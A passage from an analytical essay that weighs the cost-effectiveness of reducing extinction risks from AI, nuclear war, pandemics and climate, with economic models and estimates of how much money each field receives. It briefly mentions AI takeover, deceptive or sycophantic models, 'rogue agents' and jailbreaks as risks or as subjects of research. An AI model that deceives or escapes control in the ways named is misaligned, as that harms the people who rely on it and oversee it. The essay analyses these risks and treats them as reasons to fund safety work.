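Each further year's worth of GDP therefore halves the remaining removable risk. People spend more until the consumption they give up is worth as much as the safety they gain. The best level in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones notes that the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

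Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from the ranges above. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mainly those where the risk was small or hard to reduce.

The best level of spending depends heavily on the level of risk. With the other inputs at baseline, the formula gives zero spending once the ten-year risk falls below about 0.24%. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly, which implies spending nothing. The AI experts' estimate of 3% is about 0.4% per decade, which would justify spending between 5% and 6% of GDP. The model can't determine how much to spend while estimates of the risk differ this much.

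The zero also depends on the curve Jones chose. On that curve, the first dollar has only a limited effect. If returns were logarithmic, the first few million dollars would do far more good than later ones and would be worth spending even against a small risk.

### Why a good public investment can be a poor donation

Both results show that society should be willing to pay a lot for safety. But a donor wants to know whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. A government that values a life at $10 million should fund any measure that saves one for less. If a donor can save a life for $5,000 elsewhere, they should expect about 2,000 times as much benefit per dollar as the government requires.

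Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $400 billion and prevents at least 5 million deaths worldwide in expectation (a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk multiplied by 5 billion deaths), so it saves a life for $80,000 or less. That would be a bargain for the US government, but a malaria charity would save 16 times as many lives with the same money. Shulman and Thornley think the reduction in risk is closer to 0.5 percentage points, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. A donor could do better than the programme's average by funding only its most cost-effective parts.

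The gap is wider in Jones's model. If the model describes the US, with an annual GDP of about $28 trillion, even the first basis point costs around $800 billion, or about 200 times what a donor should pay when counting only people alive today. Someone can therefore accept the model in full and still donate to malaria charities. This does not show that AI safety is a bad donation, because Jones was not trying to estimate what a small research grant achieves.

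Shulman and Thornley's argument may be more useful to a donor as a reason to fund advocacy. If governments are badly underspending by their own standards, a small campaign might persuade them to spend much more.

Shulman and Thornley's argument deliberately leaves out future generations. A government that gave future people full weight would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. Shulman and Thornley would add only what citizens are willing to give for future generations. For example, $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, enough to build large refuges where survivors could start again. Individual donors don't need voters' consent, so they have to decide for themselves how much weight to give future people.

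### Adding the centuries to come

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

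f·r × v/r = f·v.

Cutting the risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 1%, because the risk cancels out of the calculation. When the risk is 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries. When the risk is 1%, the same cut raises the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, but it protects a future worth 100 centuries.

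The philosopher David Thorstad built on this model, which he credits to Ord, in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He argues that the belief that extinction is likely this century is in tension with the belief that preventing it has astronomical value, although people who hold the first often hold the second. In the model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only the value of one century, v. Higher risk also makes each basis point of reduction less valuable, because an absolute cut of d is worth d·v/r. A one-basis-point cut is worth 100 times as much in a world with a 0.2% risk per century as in a world with a 20% risk.

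Thorstad then tests whether other assumptions can restore the astronomical values. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains the value of half a century like this one when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. These gains are larger, but they depend even more on the risk being low. If every century is instead worth the same, cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century gains only five-ninths of a century at 20% risk.

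### Thorstad's three charges

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), later published in the journal *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad applies this reasoning to well-known estimates. In one of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed a billion more years on Earth and 10^16 future lives, and concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

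Thorstad objects that this figure uses *cumulative* risk, the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in every century would have to be below about two in a million. Nobody alive today can bring that about, though people can change the risk in this century and perhaps the next few. Surviving this century does not ensure that humanity survives the ten million that follow.

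Another criticism is that people who estimate one risk ignore the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that removes 1% of the risk of extinction from biological causes. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years. In one of their models, where that risk is 0.005% to 0.014% per century, the programme costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved.

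Thorstad redid the calculation with a total extinction risk of 20% per century, most of it unrelated to biology. The cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, because something else would probably cause extinction even if the programme succeeded. If we also assume that the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost reaches $35,000 to $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, it would be $1,800 to $5,000. All of these costs are far above $100, although many governments would still accept the lower ones.

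This result depends mostly on the 20% figure. People who give such figures usually mean them for this century alone, and a constant risk of 20% per century would leave humanity only an 11% chance of lasting another thousand years. Thorstad adopts their view that risk is high now but not their view that it will fall. He replies that they have to argue that it will fall, because their conclusion depends on it.

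Shulman and Thornley criticise a related habit of comparing estimates that count future generations with the much higher sums governments accept for health care, which don't count them. That comparison makes almost anything look worth funding. Their example is Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on extinction, whose figure of $2.50 for asteroid defence is so low because it counts future generations. Both early estimates have versions that avoid this problem. Matheny cites a calculation that would justify spending $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only one generation left. Millett and Snyder-Beattie get $770 to $30,000 per year of life when they discount the future at 1% a year and take the risk from a survey.

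Thorstad's remaining objection is that estimates like Bostrom's assume the Earth stays nearly full, even though women now have about 2.3 children each on average and the number is falling. One projection suggests that if it settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Thorstad considers the counterargument that groups with large families will eventually make up most of the population, and replies that their birth rates are falling too and that children often don't copy their parents. That may be right for the next century or two, but a birth rate that stays at 1.66 for a thousand centuries is as hard to believe as an Earth that stays nearly full for that long.

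### If the danger passes

Thorstad thinks the best reply to his argument is the *time of perils* hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humanity is unusually vulnerable now because it gained dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, and the risk will fall sharply if people get through this period. Surviving this century would then make a very long future possible.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level. If V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

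f·v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The part before the plus sign is never more than f·v, so any astronomical value has to come from the rest. *High risk, low reward* gives these values for a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
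| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The value of reducing the risk can be very large only if the danger ends soon and the risk stays tiny afterwards. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, staying alive is worth almost any effort. But if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the time they have left.

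The risk might fall that far if humanity grew wiser, as Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would cut the risk a thousandfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But the model assumes that the danger comes from consumption, while the main worries are about technologies. Colonies on other planets would protect against an asteroid, but probably not against a hostile AI that had already taken over the Earth.

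Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing AI with other causes. If AI could make the future safe, the next few decades might determine most of the future's value, and avoiding an AI catastrophe would be worth far more than it is in the simple model.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a small chance of reaching very low risk keeps the expected value very large. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance to the table's 160v entry, and a 99% chance to a 20% risk that lasts forever, should value the 10% cut at about 1.7v. That is 17 times the simple model's answer, and most of it comes from the 1% chance. Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils would have to be very strong to cancel this out. But the argument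 then depends on a small probability of an enormous payoff, and some people refuse to base their decisions on such payoffs.

The table below turns these views into illustrative break-even prices. It assumes that each century contains a trillion years of life (10 billion people for 100 years) and that a year is worth $100. The second row assumes 25 billion future people who each live for 80 years.

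| What the donor counts | Years of life per basis point | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 27 million | $2.7 billion |
| Also 25 billion future people | 230 million | $23 billion |
| All future centuries, at 20% risk | 500 million | $50 billion |
| All future centuries, at 0.1% risk | 100 billion | $10 trillion |
| All future centuries, at 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.01% | 800 billion | $80 trillion |

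The highest price is about 30,000 times the lowest. At $80 trillion, one basis point would be worth nearly three years of American GDP, the kind of sacrifice Shulman and Thornley say no democracy would accept. Thorstad's arguments can lower the price a lot, but the third row is still almost 20 times the first. In his model, the value of preventing extinction is much less than astronomical but still much higher than a count of people alive today would suggest.

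### People who will exist anyway

Many people would count only the first row. On a *person-affecting* view, an act is good only if it is good for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive.

Lewis estimated how valuable prevention is on this view. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over a century and a programme that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of that risk. His simulations gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life. This is cheaper than some of the health care that rich countries buy, but about 90 times as expensive as Coefficient Giving's standard.

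That average probably makes the programme look too expensive. By Lewis's figures, $1 billion saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or about one year for every $3,000. The average of the simulated costs is higher because the simulations in which the money achieved very little have huge costs per year of life saved. A donor who wants to save as much life as possible should use the $3,000 figure.

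The inputs matter even more. A reader of Lewis assumed a 10% risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. With the same moral view, this gives $125 per life, roughly 800 times cheaper than Lewis's figure. People who reject any duty to future generations therefore can't dismiss extinction risk unless they also think it is low or expensive to reduce.

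Person-affecting views differ on who counts. If only people alive now count, a disaster in 2035 is much worse than one in 2095. Other versions also count anyone who will exist whatever we do, since planting a bomb with a 1,000-year timer seems wrong even though its victims are not yet born. Carl Shulman, replying to Lewis, pointed out that small changes today affect who meets whom and which children they conceive, so hardly any particular person in the distant future will exist whatever we do. The view would have to count how many future people there are and ignore who they are.

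Some people also think that future suffering counts but future happiness doesn't. This view could imply that extinction would be an improvement, because it would prevent all future human suffering.

### Not knowing whether the far future is good

Every row of the price table that includes future people assumes that their lives will be good on average. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that anyone can know this. Economic forecasts become unreliable within about ten years, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance beyond five years. By contrast, estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume good lives for 100 million years or more.

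If people know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad, the possible gains and losses cancel out, and the far future no longer affects the calculation. Kruus finds that reducing existential risk is then less cost-effective than some global health charities. If people are only partly ignorant, the comparison depends on how many people the future is likely to contain.

But the cancellation has to be nearly exact. Suppose there is a 51% chance of a good future and a 49% chance of an equally large bad one. The expected value is then 2% of what it would be if the good future were certain. In the last row of the price table, 2% is still $1.6 trillion per basis point. In the 20% row, it is $1 billion, which is less than the value of the lives of people alive today. Slight optimism therefore makes a large difference only if we expect the danger to pass.

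Slight optimism does not remove every form of cluelessness. Lowering the risk of extinction once seemed one of the few acts whose long-run effects people could be confident about. Thorstad points out that if earlier estimates missed at least three important factors, there are probably others that nobody has noticed. A donor can't avoid this problem by choosing malaria grants, because the children they save will have descendants and change the course of history in unknown ways. The near-term benefits of malaria grants are better established, though.

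### How the choice changes the ranking

These choices matter most when comparing nuclear war and climate change, which would probably leave many survivors, with AI, which might not. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear war were 4% for a global catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, and for AI they were 2.13% and 0.38%. Suppose extinction is w times as bad as a catastrophe that people survive. After separating the two outcomes, the expected harms are in proportion to

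nuclear war: 3.93 + 0.074w
AI: 1.75 + 0.38w.

AI and nuclear war are equally bad when w is about 7. If only deaths among people alive today count, w is 10 when the typical survivable catastrophe kills 10% of humanity, and AI is slightly worse. If it kills 20%, w is 5 and nuclear war is worse. The famine models discussed earlier suggest that a large nuclear war could kill far more than 20%. A donor who counts only the living and trusts the superforecasters could therefore reasonably rank nuclear war first.

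Counting future people makes w much larger. Even with a 20% risk in every century, extinction destroys over 90 times as many years of life as a catastrophe that kills a fifth of humanity and is followed by a full recovery. For very large values of w, only the extinction figures matter, and AI is about five times as bad as nuclear war. AI is worse than nuclear war for any value of w if we use the AI experts' medians of 12% and 3% for AI and the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war.

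Shulman and Thornley describe the same shift in public budgets. Ord estimates about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one. A government focused on saving its citizens would spend a lot on preventing nuclear war, while one focused on the far future would move some of that money to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

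That reasoning assumes that survivors would recover completely. A nuclear war could leave them with worse governments or less able to deal with the next danger. The people killed would also have had descendants. Thorstad cites work suggesting that, if birth rates keep falling, wars and famines could prevent between 1% and 10% as many future lives as extinction would. In that case, w is between 10 and 100 even when future people count, and AI's lead over nuclear war in the superforecasters' figures shrinks from about 5 times to between 1.2 and 3.5 times.

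Climate change loses the most importance relative to other causes when harm is measured by extinction. Much of its expected harm comes from heat, failed harvests and lost income that would never reach the threshold for a global catastrophe. Cost-benefit analysis includes all of this harm, but an estimate based on extinction doesn't directly include any of it. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, the same as for nuclear war and a hundredth of his figure for AI. Someone who thinks warming will make wars more likely, or push countries towards risky technologies, should add part of the risk from those wars and technologies to the climate figure.

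## Counting the effort already devoted to each risk

Two careful people can add up the effort devoted to the same risk and get totals that differ a hundredfold, usually because they counted different things. This happens even though neglectedness should be the easiest of the three factors to estimate, since grants and salaries, unlike the value of the far future, leave records.

The estimator first defines the problem in the same words used to estimate its scale. For pandemics, this might be work to prevent or contain a pandemic that kills more than 10% of humanity. The estimator then lists the money and staff that went directly to that work in one recent year. Listing donors, governments and companies separately helps avoid double counting, since money often passes from one to another. The estimator also decides whether and how to count indirect effort, which is progress made by people pursuing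 other goals. Finally, the estimator projects how the total will change over the years when the extra money would be used. If a quick search finds nobody working on a problem, 80,000 Hours still assumes that it gets at least $1 million a year, because some group has usually noticed it.

### AI safety

Manifund, which runs an open platform for grants, publishes the fullest list of donors in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The list's rows total about $570 million for 2025, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving, and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds a training organisation that makes its own grants, but Manifund thinks this makes little difference overall.

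Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for its AI safety work in 2025. Manifund reached $409 million by counting all of a fund that also covers other catastrophes.

These figures are mostly commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, a research group, is due to get $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. For example, if grantees spent each grant evenly over two years, starting in the year of the award, they would spend about $680 million of Coefficient Giving's money in 2026, about a third less than it expects to commit that year.

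Announcements can mislead even more. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to invest at least $1 billion this year. That sum also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. Manifund estimates the AI part at $250 million, including work on biological threats and protecting young users. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of these grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Counting the full $1 billion instead of $250 million would raise the field's total for 2026 from $1.85 billion to $2.6 billion.

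Governments add less. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, at about £66 million and that of its American equivalent at $10 million, for a total of about $100 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the British institute another £120 million. The institute also runs a £27 million fund for alignment research, but £5.6 million of that comes from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and some of the rest comes from donors on Manifund's list.

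Todd puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at around 1,000. Organisations devoted to AI safety employed about 600 people on technical work and 500 on policy and other work in 2025, and many academics do similar research elsewhere. As a check, dividing the 2025 funding by the number of people gives about $500,000 per person, which is plausible once computing and overheads are included. The 2026 funding would come to $1.7 million per person for the same number of people, so either the field has grown a lot or much of the money is for computing and later years.

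Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. On 80,000 Hours' scale, 1,000 staff score 6 for neglectedness and $1.85 billion scores about 3.5. 80,000 Hours would use the lower score. The shortage of people gives a graduate some reason to use the higher one, provided tractability is then defined as the effect of doubling the staff.

### The other three risks

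Todd estimates that pandemic prevention gets $1 billion a year from philanthropy, and that total spending against worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. The British package also includes £165 million for using AI against biological threats, monitoring diseases and developing treatments. Most of this belongs in the pandemic total, although it is labelled as AI spending. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million more in credits for using their models, which probably cost the companies less than that to provide.

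The figures for nuclear war are the weakest. At the start of this decade, foundations gave tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce the risk, and the largest of them, the MacArthur Foundation, has since left the field. The US government spends over $2 billion a year on securing nuclear material and preventing the spread of weapons, and tens of billions on its nuclear forces. Someone who believes deterrence prevents war could count the spending on forces too, which would make nuclear war look about a thousand times less neglected than if only the foundations' grants were counted.

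For climate change, Todd's figures for 2024 are $6–10 billion from philanthropy, tens of billions in American government grants, and $1.6 trillion in finance of all kinds.

| Risk | Year | Donors | Governments | All sources | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2025 | $570 million | about $100 million (British and American institutes) | unknown, since company spending is | about 1,000 on alignment and control |
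| AI safety | 2026, expected | $1.85 billion | about $100 million, plus new British money | unknown | probably more |
| Pandemics | mid-2020s | $1 billion for prevention | included in the total | under $10 billion for worst cases | unknown |
| Nuclear war | early 2020s | tens of millions | over $2 billion in the US | at least a few billion, without the arsenals | unknown |
| Climate change | 2024 | $6–10 billion | tens of billions in US grants | $1.6 trillion | probably millions |

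### How far the boundary moves the result

Climate change gets 6 to 10 times as much philanthropy as pandemic prevention. It gets over 160 times as much total funding if spending against worst-case pandemics is just under $10 billion. 80,000 Hours has put that spending at $1–2 billion, which would raise the ratio to between 800 and 1,600. On the logarithmic scale, pandemics therefore score 1.6 to 6.4 points higher than climate change on neglectedness. This range comes from differences in how spending is estimated, mostly in what the estimator includes.

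The larger ratios compare a broad total with a narrow one. Much climate finance comes from investors who expect a solar farm to make a profit. That money still cuts emissions, so it should count, but by the same standard the pandemic total should include hospitals, vaccine companies and routine disease surveillance, which would also help in a worst-case pandemic. The $1 billion from donors and the $1–2 billion total probably don't cover the same work either. If they did, donors would be paying for at least half of it, which seems unlikely for something governments also care about. Much of the $1 billion probably goes to ordinary outbreaks.

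A donor choosing between two charities will probably learn most from the philanthropic ratio, because other donors are most likely to have already funded the best charities. A government setting a budget should also look at public spending.

The count also depends on how a field is divided. Todd counts only tens of people working directly on preventing someone from using AI to seize power, compared with the 1,000 on alignment and control. Using the larger number for both would underrate the neglectedness of the smaller area by perhaps three or four points.

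### Safety work inside AI companies

Training a model to resist *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick it into breaking its rules) makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company would pay for much of this work whatever donors did. Suppose that, besides Todd's 1,000 researchers, AI companies employ 2,000 people to make their products reliable and hard to misuse. The total is 1,200 if a tenth of their work also lowers the risk of catastrophe, and 3,000 if all of it does. Choosing between these totals changes the neglectedness score by less than one point, so the choice doesn't need a long debate.

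Counting indirect effort more broadly could change the score much more. Todd says people at AI companies, which attract hundreds of billions of dollars a year, often expect to deal with the dangers as a normal part of building the systems. If 1% of a $300 billion investment went to work that happened to make AI controllable, that would be $3 billion, more than donors expect to give in 2026. If this work counts, an extra dollar is a smaller proportional increase than the grant figures imply.

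The same investment also creates the danger, but that effect belongs in the estimates of scale and tractability and should not be subtracted from the effort already devoted to the risk. Political spending shows the problem with subtraction. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, and rival funds that favour safety rules and have since become a major force. If each side spent $100 million, subtraction would leave zero, as though nobody had tried any of the obvious ways to campaign for AI safety. Opposition makes the next dollar less effective, or sometimes more urgent, but the safety campaigners would still have used their best ideas already.

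Governments can also get companies to work on a risk without funding the work. In December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised to monitor whether their models get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is directly relevant to the risk of losing control of AI.

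How much this adds depends on what the companies would have done anyway. The accord behind the agreement is not legally binding, and Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several signers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. Suppose each of the six companies has a team of 30 people, or 180 in all. If four companies already had such teams, and the other two filled half their positions with staff from existing safety work, only 30 people would be new, and the other 150 may already be in the count.

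### When AI systems do the research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark withheld from them and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop theirs. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

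These agents are clearly doing alignment research, but counting each one as a researcher would be a mistake. A company could then start 10,000 of them in an afternoon and make AI safety look eleven times less neglected. It makes more sense to ask how much faster the whole job gets done. Suppose agents can do a share s of the work almost instantly, and people still have to do the rest at their old speed. The work then goes at most

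1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. If s is 50%, then 1,000 people with agents do the work of at most 2,000. If s is 90%, they do the work of 10,000.

The experiment shows that s is high for failures that public benchmarks can measure, but it provides much less evidence about the rest of the field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues for caution there because alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything could make errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and people might then trust an unsafe system. Automated research on such tasks should therefore count for less in an estimate of existing effort, and some of it could do more harm than good.

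For now, an estimator might treat work on measurable failures as far less neglected than it would appear from the number of human researchers, and leave the score for vaguer problems roughly unchanged. An estimator who counts dollars should not add the agents separately, because computing budgets already include the cost of running them.

### Effort still to come

Coefficient Giving's annual AI commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If we counted only that funder's money, using the 2024 figure in 2026 would overstate neglectedness by 1.6 points. A graduate starting a 30-year career needs a forecast even more than a donor does.

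Much of the new money may come from AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The projection is based on about $370 billion in philanthropic assets held by the OpenAI Foundation and by Anthropic's founders and employees, and assumes they give away 10% a year.

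Most of that money will go to other causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville 2026) treats the flow as a funnel: donors must be able to sell their shares, decide to give the money away, and choose AI safety. For illustration, if donors can sell half of the $370 billion, give away 10% of the proceeds each year, and direct 10% of those gifts to AI safety, the field would get another $1.85 billion a year, doubling the 2026 total. If only 2% of the gifts went to AI safety, the increase would be $370 million a year.

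The money could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that existing donors such as Dustin Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI too. One commenter cited a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher.

Suppose the field will get $3.7 billion a year, with a 10% chance that a crash cuts this to $740 million. The expected total is $3.4 billion. But neglectedness is one divided by the total, and its average is the same as for a field certain to get $2.6 billion, because an extra dollar adds proportionally much more after a crash. A donor could take advantage of this by holding some money back in assets that don't rise and fall with AI. One of Chen's commenters fairly objects that money for AI safety may be much less useful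 if AI has stalled.

### When neglect is a good sign

The reason a field is small matters more than its size. Everyone else may have overlooked it, or the people who looked may have found nothing useful to do.

Neglect of a risk is most encouraging when the people who would benefit from reducing it cannot vote or pay. Todd says this is why society underinvests in protecting future generations. People alive now face a similar problem when a company takes a risk with an AI system, because the company keeps most of the profit if things go well, while the rest of the world bears most of the harm if they don't. According to 80,000 Hours, someone who cares about a problem ten times as much as the average person should expect to do about ten times as much good there, by their own standards, because others will have left good opportunities unfunded.

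Ageing research is a less encouraging case. Its budget is small partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard, and the estimator should treat their opinion as evidence about tractability.

It therefore helps to find out what the people who stayed away from a field believed. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted that the problem was real or close, not that research could help, so the field's small size in 2015 was poor evidence that the work was hopeless. A foundation's decision to leave nuclear security after many years is harder to interpret. The foundation may have learned that its grants achieved little, or its board may have wanted a change.

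The suspicion that nothing can be done about a neglected problem has to be very strong to outweigh a large difference in funding. Suppose two problems look the same except that one gets a hundredth of the money. A 50% chance that nothing can be done about the less-funded problem halves its expected tractability, but the next dollar still does 50 times as much good there. The chance would have to be 99% to cancel the advantage.

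Someone who searches hundreds of problems for the most neglected ones will find a disproportionate number that are hopeless, so even a 99% chance that a problem is hopeless is not absurd in the most extreme cases. Before moving any money to such a problem, a donor should ask a few people who used to work on it why they stopped.

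## Estimating how much more effort would help

People may have left a neglected field because its problem was too hard. For most research on catastrophic risks, though, nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts giving every child a laptop, whose cost anyone could estimate fairly well, with building an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence, where even the order of magnitude is a guess. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, developed a model for estimating the value of extra work on such problems.

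### A problem of unknown difficulty

In the model, a problem has a difficulty D, which is the total amount of money or work that solves it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, so the estimator chooses x, the smallest amount that could plausibly be enough, and y, the largest amount that it could plausibly take. Every order of magnitude between x and y then gets the same probability, which makes the distribution of D *log-uniform*. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

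ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If x is $100 million and y is $1 trillion, the range covers four orders of magnitude, each with a 25% chance of containing D. Spending $1 billion gives a 25% chance of success, and spending $10 billion gives 50%. Every doubling of spending adds 7.5 percentage points, whether from $200 million to $400 million or from $200 billion to $400 billion. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the problem is solved all at once.

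Cotton-Barratt also suggests, as a rough test, using the model only if no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than 30% likely to contain D. The example passes this test, but someone fairly sure that a job will cost between $1 billion and $3 billion should use that knowledge instead.

Replacing the whole range for D with a best guess can make extra spending seem more or less useful than it is. Suppose other people will spend $10 billion. With the range above, another $1 billion raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point. If we used a best guess of $10.5 billion instead, that $1 billion would seem certain to solve the problem. It would seem useless if the best guess were $50 billion.

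### What the next dollar adds

The slope of the formula gives the chance that one more dollar, on top of z, solves the problem:

1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

At $1 billion of spending, an extra $1 million has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of turning failure into success. At $10 billion, the chance is a tenth of that.

This is the estimate before anyone starts work. If the field has already spent z without success, D must be larger than z, so the range now runs from z to y and the chance becomes

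1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

If $1 billion has been spent without solving the problem, the next $1 million has a 1 in 6,900 chance of solving it. This is higher than the earlier figure because that figure allowed for a 25% chance that somebody would solve the problem before spending reached $1 billion, in which case the next $1 million would have added nothing.

Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the problem is solvable, as he explained when a reader asked how long to practise a levitation spell from the Harry Potter books before expecting it to work. If the problem might be unsolvable, the estimator multiplies the model's result by the probability that it is solvable, which falls as attempts fail. If a problem had an even chance of being solvable at the start, spending $1 billion without solving it would lower that chance to 43%, and the next $1 million would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of solving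 it.

How much more effort would help also depends on which approaches people have tried. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can keep working on an old approach or spend resources to think of a new one. When an approach fails, the researcher can't tell whether it was a bad idea or the problem is just hard. If several newer approaches then fail too, the problem is probably hard, so the first approach may have been better than it seemed. The best strategy therefore sometimes returns to abandoned approaches, which would never make sense if the difficulty were known. Similarly, an estimator should be slow to dismiss a line of safety research just because its first few years produced nothing.

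### The value of solving a problem sooner

Someone will probably solve many of these problems eventually, so an extra dollar mostly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt (2014) estimates the value of that dollar in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. If a field is spending R dollars a year when it finds the solution, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. If having the solution is worth B a year, the extra dollar produces B/R of value.

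The solution may come many years from now, when the field is larger and a dollar saves less time. Suppose funding grows at a rate f. Let z be the total spent so far and p the probability of success by the time the total reaches y. With a log-uniform difficulty, the chance of success is then the same every year, at about p × f / ln(y/z). Adding up the benefit over all future years gives

(B/R) × [p × f / ln(y/z)] × [1 + 1/(1+f) + 1/(1+f)² + …].

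For slow growth, the last bracket is about 1/f, so the growth rate cancels and leaves

B × p / (R × ln(y/z)),

where R is now the current annual spending. Cotton-Barratt recommends this version for a first estimate. It also matches the three-factor framework, although he did not set out to reproduce it: B is scale, 1/R is neglectedness and p / ln(y/z) is tractability.

He tries it on nuclear fusion in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*. He puts current effort at $5 billion a year, which he raised from $1.5 billion of actual spending to allow for other resources. He guesses that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world economy, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each extra dollar brings

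$1,000 billion × 0.5 / ($5 billion × 4.6) = $22

of benefit. The most speculative input has the least effect. If reaching a 50% chance took 10,000 times past spending instead of 100, the benefit would fall only to $11. An error of a factor of 100 in the value of fusion would change the answer by a factor of 100.

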